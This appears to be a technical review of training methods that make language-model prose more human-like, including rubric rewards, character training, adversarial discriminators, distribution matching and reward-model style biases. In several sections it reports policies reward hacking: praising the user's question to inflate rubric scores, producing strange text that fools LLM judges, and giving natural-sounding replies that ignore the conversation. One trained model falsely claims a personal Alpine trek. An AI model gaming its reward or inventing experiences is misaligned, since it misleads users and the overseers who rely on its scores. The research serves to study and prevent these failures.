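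The WRL reward model, built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached a rank correlation of 0.946 with the intended order, which means it ordered about 97% of pairs correctly, close to the human annotators' 98%. Existing scalar models of similar size did worse, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, used as a judge without extra training, did nearly as well as the WRL model. The WRL model's main advantage over a large judge is therefore that it costs less.

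WRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on WritingBench from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100, while training with an LLM judge raised it to 62.1. The stronger Qwen3-8B gained only 1.3 points from WRL. Scores for meeting style requirements also rose, but WritingBench rewarded gibberish in the Writing-Zero experiment, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of better prose.

This design measures whether a response does what the prompt asked. If the prompt requests a casual tone, the reward model should favor a casual response. If the prompt doesn't mention tone, the reward model's training gives it little basis for penalizing clichés, especially since DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the good and the bad examples. WRL is therefore better suited to training a model to follow a specified style than to making its default voice more natural.

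### Scoring against written criteria

A developer can also write a rubric and have an LLM judge check each response against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions in medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. Its template for writing rubrics classes critical facts and safety checks as "Essential" and style as "Optional". If the weights of the two classes are far enough apart, good wording can't make up for a missing fact.

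The simplest way to turn the judge's verdicts into a reward is to add up points. Suppose a rubric gives two points for correct advice, one for plain language and one for concrete detail. A correct answer full of vague jargon scores two, the same as a plainly written answer with concrete detail but bad advice. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and also points out that fixed points reflect how important a criterion is in general, even if it hardly distinguishes between the policy's current responses.

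Their solution comes from the statistics of exams, where some questions separate strong and weak students better than others. In the standard two-parameter model, a response of quality $\theta$ satisfies a criterion with probability

$$P(\text{satisfied}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $b$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A network predicts both values from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and criteria with a higher $a$ then count for more. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That may hold for several criteria about clear prose, but it is doubtful for a rubric that combines accuracy, warmth and brevity.

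In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to style. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on just over 5,000 examples. One rubric, "Plain Narrative", scores a response's voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5. Its criteria include short sentences, physical detail and restrained emotion, and any hint of artificiality counts as "a significant failure". It also ranks authenticity of style above technical correctness, which might suit a story but would be risky for medical advice.

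Early in training, the policy learned to exploit the rubrics. Huang and colleagues examined responses with suspiciously high rewards, identified recurring tricks and wrote a filter for two of them: praising the user's question and praising the response itself. The filter catches "This is a great question" but allows "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", which praises the topic. A response that fails the filter gets no reward, however good the rest is. They report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed them to train for longer.

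The filter targets two common habits of AI prose, but the evidence that the model sounds less like AI overall is thin. Its average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but Huang and colleagues rely on sample outputs for the claim about tone. In one, a user asks when the model has felt most alive. The original Qwen model answers that it has no such experiences and asks about the user's. The trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache". This reply falsely claims personal experience, and its style is far from the short sentences and restrained emotion specified in the rubric.

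Rubrics can also change during training. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps basic criteria, such as correctness, fixed and lets a language model revise the others. Its instructions discourage drastic changes while the policy is learning well. They also include a sample of the lessons the system should record, which is that a rubric for "wit" can encourage sarcasm and needs tighter wording. The sample comes from a template, not an experiment, but it shows why a short description of a style is hard to use as a reward. A judge may accept sarcasm as wit, and the policy will then produce more of it.

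### Training a character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written "constitution" for each of 11 characters, including humorous, nonchalant, loving and poetic ones. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements describing who the model should be, such as a promise to find thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.

A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student model answers the same prompts in its default voice. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's responses to its own, without a judge scoring either. The pairs are cheap to produce and need no human labels, but the two responses differ in more than character. The teacher is a different model, so the student may also learn the teacher's stock phrases and formatting.

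In a second stage, the student writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, then trains on 12,000 of these texts with SFT. To test whether the character lasted, the researchers began conversations with a response from the original model and had the trained model continue. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 after the first stage and 0.95 after both. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B.

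The trained models also sounded less exaggerated than models given a character by manipulating their internal activations, a method that made one sarcastic model write long strings of capital letters. An LLM judge rated the trained models' responses more coherent in 78% to 94% of comparisons with that method. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher, so it may have favored responses that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend adding human raters. They didn't measure whether the trained models sounded more like people or less like AI.

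They also report that training had little effect on general ability, except when the character was deliberately harmful. Results on individual tests were more mixed. With the loving character, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which includes many common misconceptions, but rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about language.

### Preserving more than one style

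Training different models for the same character makes them more alike. Maiya and colleagues measured which of about 150 traits each of their three models tended to express. The average rank correlation between the models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. A developer who wants a consistent assistant may welcome this, but a novelist who asks for four story ideas wants them to differ.

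Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO to give more weight to good responses that are unusual. Their data came from a Reddit forum where people post story prompts and others reply with stories. Within each pair of stories, the one with more upvotes is the preferred one. The new loss multiplies the usual DPO loss by a weight $\delta_w$:

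$$\mathcal{L} = -\delta_w \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred story, $y_l$ is the other story, and $\delta_w$ depends on how much the preferred story differs in meaning, style or both from all the other stories for the same prompt. To compare styles, the researchers used a model that gives similar representations to texts likely to have the same author.

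The weights for each prompt have a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 from the others, subtracting the smallest distance and rescaling gives weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. A comparison won by the most unusual story then counts twice as much as it would in ordinary DPO, and one won by the most typical story has no effect.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with weights for both meaning and style. The trained model's stories were nearly as varied as the human ones, and a reward model trained on upvotes rated their quality close to GPT-4o's. One prompt was a line of dialogue in which someone asks a new king why he is shaking. GPT-4o wrote four stories about a new leader's self-doubt. The Llama model's stories included one about a president who can't bring himself to take a life and another about a young bear prince facing an arranged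 marriage.

In a blind comparison, evaluators always judged the new model's set of four stories more diverse than GPT-4o's. They found the best story in the new model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24%. They judged the new method's stories more diverse than ordinary DPO's in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. The evaluators were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries instead of full stories, so this comparison can't show whether the stories varied in style. Only the automatic measure provides evidence of that.

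The method needs at least three responses to each prompt, because two responses are always equally far from each other. With a maximum of four per prompt, quality fell, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced the added variety. The weights depend only on differences between the training stories, so they don't change when the policy starts to repeat a new phrase. Chung and colleagues tested the method only on fixed datasets and leave open whether it would work in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new text.

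## Rewards learned from human-written text

Developers can derive a reward from human writing that nobody has compared or scored. They collect text written by people, add text written by the policy, and reward the policy for text that is hard to distinguish from the human sample. Each text needs only a label for its origin, which the developers already know. In the simplest version, they train a classifier once to tell the two sources apart and keep it fixed while the policy trains.

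### A fixed judge of human and machine text

Zhang and colleagues gave their companion chatbot, Echo-N1, a human-likeness reward for everyday chat as well as its empathy reward. The judge is a language model that they trained to reason about a reply and then label it "human" or "machine". The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{human} \mid x) > p(\text{machine} \mid x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

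where $x$ is either the reply alone or the reply with the conversation before it. A reply that the judge considers 51% likely to be human earns as much as one at 99%. In a separate test with a scalar empathy model, Zhang and colleagues found that all-or-nothing rewards like this delayed reward hacking compared with continuous ones.

The human examples came from annotators who chatted with each other in pairs for four or five days. The researchers combined these with model-written text to make three kinds of training data:

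- **Single replies.** The judge sees one utterance without any conversation and learns what human and machine wording look like.
- **Replies in context.** In some conversations between annotators, a language model's reply replaces the final one, so the judge can also check whether a reply makes sense.
- **Replies in a shuffled context.** Two conversations swap their final user messages but keep their replies. This discourages the judge from relying on memorized surface patterns.

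Before training a judge, the team tried using a prompted leading language model as the judge. The reward kept rising during training while the policy wrote increasingly strange text. The team saved these outputs as a test set of "hard negatives", machine-written replies that had fooled an LLM judge. The table shows how often each judge labelled text correctly.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard negatives |
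|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The prompted models did no better than chance on the ordinary test set. Every hard negative is machine-written, so Gemini's score of 12.5% means it mistook seven out of eight for human writing. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

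The only judge Zhang and colleagues considered usable as a reward was the one that read the conversation as well as the reply. In the table, the judge that read only the reply was slightly more accurate on ordinary text and almost three times as accurate on the hard negatives. But using it as a reward led to severe reward hacking. The policy learned to write replies that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation.

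The two results are compatible because the hard negatives came from a policy that had learned to fool a different judge. They test whether a judge can recognize those known exploits, but a policy in training can develop new exploits that work on the current judge. A judge that never sees the user's message also can't penalize a reply for ignoring it. For example, "haha same, just got home" sounds like something a person would type, so the judge could score it highly even when the user has just written that their dog died.

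It is less clear why the policy didn't rediscover the old tricks, since two thirds of the hard negatives fooled the context-aware judge too. The empathy reward may have steered the policy away from them. The hard-negative set also seems small, because all six percentages fit a set of 96 examples.

There is little evidence of how much this reward contributed to the finished chatbot. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a public role-play benchmark, the starting model scored 2.85. The score rose to 3.08 after supervised fine-tuning and to 3.12 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came before the judge was used.

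### A discriminator that trains with the policy

A fixed judge has the same weaknesses throughout training, and a policy needs to find only one. A discriminator is a classifier that keeps training on the policy's latest text, so a trick that fools it stops working once it becomes common. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other.

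*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote the response, and the policy receives that estimate as its reward only if the response passes a separate check of correctness or quality.

The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let $\rho(z)$ be the share of human texts that have some feature $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the share of the policy's texts that have it. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of both and outputs $D(z)$, its probability that a text with that feature is human. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the correct label, and texts with feature $z$ contribute

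$$\rho(z)\log D(z) + \pi(z)\log\big(1 - D(z)\big)$$

to the total. The derivative with respect to $D(z)$ is $\rho(z)/D(z) - \pi(z)/(1 - D(z))$. Setting it to zero gives

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

In the experiments on story writing, 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than 50% of the stories by a model trained without a discriminator. If tone were the only feature and exactly 50% of the policy's stories were ominous, the best discriminator would give an ominous story a score of $0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) \approx 0.17$ and any other story $0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) \approx 0.64$. The table shows how its scores change with the policy's output.

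| Ominous share of the policy's stories | Score of an ominous story | Score of any other story |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The pressure disappears when the policy matches the human rate and reverses if the policy overshoots it. This depends on continually retraining the discriminator. If the discriminator stopped learning when the policy was at 50%, the policy would maximize its reward by never writing an ominous story again. Retraining also lets the reward detect repetition across responses, because the discriminator's score for a feature depends on how often the policy has been using it.

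Damani and colleagues also considered other ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward, such as the log-odds, $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$, which would give the ominous story above about −1.6. A story that fails the quality check gets zero, so the policy would get a higher reward for failing the check than for writing that story. Using $D$ itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which also makes training less noisy.

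### Choosing what the discriminator reads

A discriminator uses any difference that separates human-written text from machine-written text, whether or not the developer cares about it. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, presumably because each correction gave the discriminator a new length to associate with machine-written text. Training was less stable, and the stories did worse on the quality check.

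They therefore put a feature map, $\phi$, between the policy and the discriminator to convert each response into a description of the properties they want to match. For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarizes elements such as plot, style and tone, and the discriminator receives only the summary. The formula for $D^*$ then applies to the summaries rather than the stories.

The feature map also limits what the policy can learn. A summary is unlikely to mention that a story uses "not X but Y" four times, so this version of VARL does little to discourage such repetition. It is better suited to correcting a model that makes every story gloomy.

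For the story experiment, the team used 25,000 well-rated stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these stories before reinforcement learning. Since no program can verify a story, an LLM judge checked quality by comparing the policy's story with a human one. The final results came from a different judge, GPT-5.5.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the quality judge alone did slightly better, but it made the stories much more alike and less like the human ones. They had an ominous tone, and 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the stories human-like but barely improved the win rate.

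The comparison with human stories is encouraging but partly circular. GPT-5.5 labelled the 15 features, and they are the same kind of narrative property that the discriminator's summaries describe, so VARL should do well on them. The result doesn't show whether a person would find the sentences natural. The win rate was 22%, so the judge still preferred the human story almost four times out of five.

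### Why a KL penalty is a weaker restraint

Damani and colleagues compared VARL with a simpler alternative, fine-tuning on human text and then using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the fine-tuned model. They tested this on stories with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. A heavier penalty kept the stories more human-like but reduced the improvement in win rate, and even the heaviest left them further from human stories than VARL did.

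The KL penalty adds up differences in the probabilities of individual tokens, but a story's tone or structure depends on the whole text. A gloomy ending can consist of words to which the fine-tuned model assigns high probability. The penalty also pulls the policy toward the fine-tuned model rather than toward human writing. In this experiment, the fine-tuned model imitated human writing poorly. Its stories lost coherence, got stuck in loops and were further from the human feature distribution than those of the original Llama model.

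### Human-like bug fixes

VARL's clearest result is about code style. Programmers usually fix a bug by changing as little as possible, which makes the change easy to review. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 buggy Python programs with human fixes and used unit tests to check correctness. They prompted the model not to rewrite everything from scratch.

With VARL, the model fixed 65% of programs, up from 50%, and its edits closely matched human edits in size. A model trained only on the unit tests was about as accurate but often rewrote whole programs despite the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator alone both produced small edits but did little to improve accuracy.

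These results are more convincing than the story results because a program can measure both outcomes. Unit tests check whether the fix works, and the number of inserted and deleted tokens measures the size of the edit. The results also show the limits of imitation, because even with 22,000 correct human fixes to learn from, the discriminator rewarded edits that looked like fixes, and the policy did not learn to make fixes that worked.

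### Keeping the contest stable

Adversarial training can fail if either the policy or the discriminator becomes much stronger than the other. A discriminator that is nearly always right gives every response from the policy a score close to zero, so the scores provide little information about which responses were better. VARL's discriminator therefore trains only while its accuracy on the latest responses is below 80%. Half of the model text it trains on is recent, and the other half is sampled at random from the whole run. This keeps the policy from returning to an old exploit that the discriminator no longer detects. Damani and colleagues report that such measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

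The opposite problem appears when the policy becomes so good that its text looks the same as human text. A discriminator that has to choose a label can then only guess, so the policy's reward becomes random. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses this with a critic that reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer, the policy is rewarded when the critic picks wrongly, and both can receive part of the reward for a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

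The researchers found that allowing ties was crucial to performance. They tested the method on poetry as well as mathematics, using Qwen2.5 7B as the policy. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model's poems beat human poems 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best competing method they tried. As in the VARL experiment, the method greatly improved a small model, but the model still lost to people most of the time.

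### Learning written criteria from expert prose

A discriminator's reasons are hard to inspect because its output is a single number. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use human writing to improve a rubric, which a developer can read. The team, mostly at Meta, removed a section from published computer-science papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. When asked to choose the better section, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the model's version to the original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Under rubrics that GPT-5.6 designed for the task, the model's section scored higher every time.

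The team's method, RL-XAR, starts with a prompt that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given section. Another language model is given the gap between the rubrics' scores for human and model text, along with the cases where the model text scored higher, and revises the prompt to widen the gap in favor of the human text. It is instructed to use "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On papers not used for revision, the average gap went from 4.2 points in favor of the model text to 2.8 points in favor of the human text.

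The early rubrics were long checklists of a paper's claims and results, so they rewarded sections that crammed in the whole paper. The revised rubrics rewarded including only what belongs in the section. A developer can check whether these are good reasons to reward a section, which is much harder to do with a discriminator's internal calculations.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the learned rubrics. The table gives its scores on a scale where the human text scores 10. GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, and a different model supplied the reward during training.

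| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

These scores favor the trained model because they come from rubrics like those used to train it. For stories and Wikipedia articles, they come from the same learned rubrics. The researchers also compared the model's text with the original Qwen model's in blind tests, and preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. These differences are large, but the researchers had designed the method and knew what it was meant to improve.

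For papers, the team repeated the process, learning new rubrics from the faults that remained after each round of training. This was necessary because the first round replaced some faults with others. The policy's score on the first set of rubrics rose to 11.0, above the human text's score, but it scored 7.0 on a second set written to catch its remaining faults, compared with 10.4 for the original Qwen model. Another round brought the policy's score on the second set back to about 10.4.

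A rubric can also miss changes that a few lines of code would catch. In the story task, the trained model's sentences became almost 60% longer than those of the human authors. Li and colleagues added a second reward, calculated by a program that compares features such as sentence length in the model's text and the human continuation. The table shows the effect.

| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
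|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in words | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code reward brought all three features closer to the human values and left the LLM judge's rubric score unchanged. The judge therefore responded little to sentence length, even though the task was to continue the story in the author's style.

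### Matching distributions directly

The code reward compares a few chosen features, while other methods try to match the policy's overall distribution to the human one without training a judge. Rosmine's *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, a May 2026 post on a machine-learning blog, presented one such algorithm, DFT. It is based on the observation that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce individual examples, so the overall distribution of its outputs can still differ from that of the examples.

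Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web documents and compared their output with held-out human documents. The measures were maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), word-frequency distance, and how often GPT-5.4 mini preferred the model's text to the human text. The post reports twice the judge's win rate, so the table halves those scores.

| Model size | MMD, SFT | MMD, DFT | Win rate, SFT | Win rate, DFT |
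|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.047 | 0.025 | 13.5% | 20% |
| 8 billion | 0.041 | 0.023 | 18.5% | 28% |
| 14 billion | 0.037 | 0.018 | 24.5% | 40% |

A lower MMD means a closer match, and a win rate of 50% means the judge had no preference. The word-frequency distance improved for the two larger models and got slightly worse for the smallest. The SFT baseline is unusually strong because Rosmine took the best SFT result for each measure across many training and sampling settings, while DFT had to use one setting for all measures.

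DFT also reduced the trade-off between repetitive text at low temperatures and erratic text at high ones. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. The next table shows how many texts had three consecutive sentences that began with the same word, and how many contained non-English characters.

| Source | Repeated sentence openings | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human documents | 17.4% | 0.1% |
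| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| DFT | 18.6% | 8.1% |

DFT came close to the human rate of repetition, with far fewer stray characters than SFT produced at a similar rate. But about one DFT text in twelve contained non-English characters, roughly 80 times the human rate. The AI-text classifier Pangram nevertheless rated a sample of 100 DFT outputs as entirely human. Rosmine acknowledges that a statistical test can still distinguish DFT's word frequencies from people's.

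The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody else can check it, because the algorithm is proprietary and its inventor, who is offering it as a service, designed and ran the evaluation. If DFT directly reduces something like MMD, a large improvement in MMD is expected and is weaker evidence of better writing. The judge is also a poor measure of human-likeness, since it preferred text by Claude 4.6 to the human documents 94% of the time. A win rate that rises toward 50% could therefore partly reflect a closer match to language models' preferences. Judges from other companies also favored DFT over the baseline, but they may share those preferences.

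Rosmine had first tried TextGAIL, an earlier adversarial method. It beat SFT on outputs of 64 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens it became unstable despite many modifications. This instability supports the concern about instability in VARL and gives researchers a reason to look for methods without a discriminator.

### Energy-based feature matching

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes energy-based fine-tuning, a method with a similar aim. A frozen copy of the starting model processes each text, and its activations at three depths form a vector, $\phi$, that represents the text. Training moves the average representation of the policy's continuations toward that of the reference continuations for the same prompt. The squared distance between the two averages is a form of MMD in which the similarity of two texts is the dot product of their representations.

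To reduce this distance, the policy writes $n$ continuations, $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_n$, and each gets the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

where $y$ is the reference continuation. The first term rewards similarity to the reference text and the second penalizes similarity to the policy's other attempts. Suppose the policy writes three continuations, two identical and one completely different, and each has a similarity of 0.7 to the reference. The identical ones have an average similarity of 0.5 to the other attempts, so they earn $2(0.7 - 0.5) = 0.4$ each. The different one earns $2(0.7 - 0) = 1.4$. The reward therefore encourages variety without a separate rule for it, as long as the varied text also resembles the reference.

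The researchers tested the method on code and translation. They compared it with SFT and with training on unit tests, using Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions. Accuracy below is the average share of coding problems the model solved with its most likely answer, and a lower feature distance is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.4% | 0.361 |
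| SFT | 48.3% | 0.315 |
| Unit tests | 53.5% | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning matched the accuracy of training on unit tests without using any tests. It also came closest to the reference text, while training on unit tests moved the model further from it.

The method minimizes feature distance, so its success on that measure is unsurprising. The gains in accuracy are stronger evidence. Translation also improved, scoring 0.725 on a standard quality measure, compared with 0.717 for SFT. But the researchers didn't test prose style, and their main experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is also uncertain which properties of a text the features capture. Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random ones hurt results only modestly, so the method doesn't depend much on what the model had learned about language.

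### Whose writing sets the standard

All these methods treat the human sample as correct by definition, so the developer specifies the style by choosing the sample. In Echo-N1, the researchers corrected the annotators' typing errors, removed their verbal tics and sometimes reordered their messages, so the judge learned to recognize tidied conversation. In the Turing tests that Hasan and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, small typos were among the signs of a human speaker.

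The story continuations in the Meta study came from public-domain books, and the researchers used prize-winning authors to develop the rubrics. These authors used almost one semicolon per 100 words. Rewarding a model for matching them suits continuations of old novels, but it would teach a chatbot dated punctuation. Rosmine's web documents are a better guide to blogs and news articles, but Rosmine expects the resulting model to be worse at fiction. Recent web pages also include model-written text.

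The quality of the sample matters as well as its type. Li and colleagues sorted human papers into three groups by writing quality and scored them with the learned rubrics. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6's text by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the worst by only 0.37. Mediocre human writing would therefore give the method little to learn from when the policy is a strong model.

Human samples also contain personal anecdotes, so these methods can reward a policy for inventing anecdotes of its own unless the developer removes such passages or separately penalizes false claims of experience.

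## Unintended style preferences in reward models

A reward model trained to score helpfulness also learns to score style, because its preference data doesn't separate the two. Researchers have tried to remove these style preferences by adding training data, editing the reward model's internal activations, and adapting the edits to each dataset. These corrections can go too far or strengthen another unwanted preference.

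### Changing one feature at a time

Longer responses often contain more information, so a reward model that favors them may be rewarding the information or the length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) separated such effects by altering one feature of a response at a time: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In the paper's example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

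GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, GPT-4o also rewrote the altered version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. There were 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those required technical knowledge.

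Let $\Delta s_i$ be the altered version's score minus the other version's score for pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the altered version and 0 otherwise. The study used two measures:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model favors the altered version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Both are needed because skew doesn't show whether the model and the human majority favor the altered version in the same pairs. If each favors it in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, their skews match even though miscalibration is 100%.

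The four reward models, all trained on the same open preference dataset, favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The models favored the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer version about 61% of the time, also far more often than people did. They favored the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

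People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. However, people and reward models disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. Three LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favored sycophantic versions roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human labels. The reported agreement rate implies that the judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs with a clear majority.

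The training data explains part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. They may have chosen the responses with jargon because technical answers also tend to be more detailed. When jargon was almost the only difference between two responses, people usually rejected the one that contained it.

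### Adding counterexamples to the data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The altered response was still labeled as rejected, so the new pair linked the feature with rejection. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary pairs for two of the features, structure and jargon.

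The table shows the changes in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means closer agreement with people.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

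The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the intervals for miscalibration include zero. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The small increases for structure and sycophancy may be chance, but a plausible cause is that every new pair taught the reward models to favor these features less, when they already favored them no more often than people did. To avoid this, a designer could measure the human rate first and add counterexamples only for features that the reward model favors more often than people do. Fine-tuning one set of models on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered their skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

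### Removing a feature from the activations

Other methods edit a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer turns these into a score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that represents an unwanted feature, then removed that direction.

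To find the direction for length, they collected concise and verbose correct answers to the same school mathematics problems. They averaged the activations $\mathbf{h}^+$ of the verbose answers and $\mathbf{h}^-$ of the concise ones, then scaled the difference to length 1:

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-}{\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-\|} \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

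The second formula is the correction. With $\alpha = 1$, it removes the entire component along $\mathbf{p}$, so two responses whose activations differ only in that direction get the same score.

One study tested five reward models on how often they scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. If length had no effect, the verbose and concise correct answers would win equally often. An older reward model strongly favored the verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. The study's correction reduced the gap between verbose and concise win rates in both cases, because it removes the direction associated with length whether the model rewards length or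 penalizes it.

The reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing a direction for uncertainty reduced this penalty. Afterward, the models still favored direct answers to questions they could judge correctly and favored hedged answers to questions they got wrong.

The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the uncertainty correction. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct picks rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

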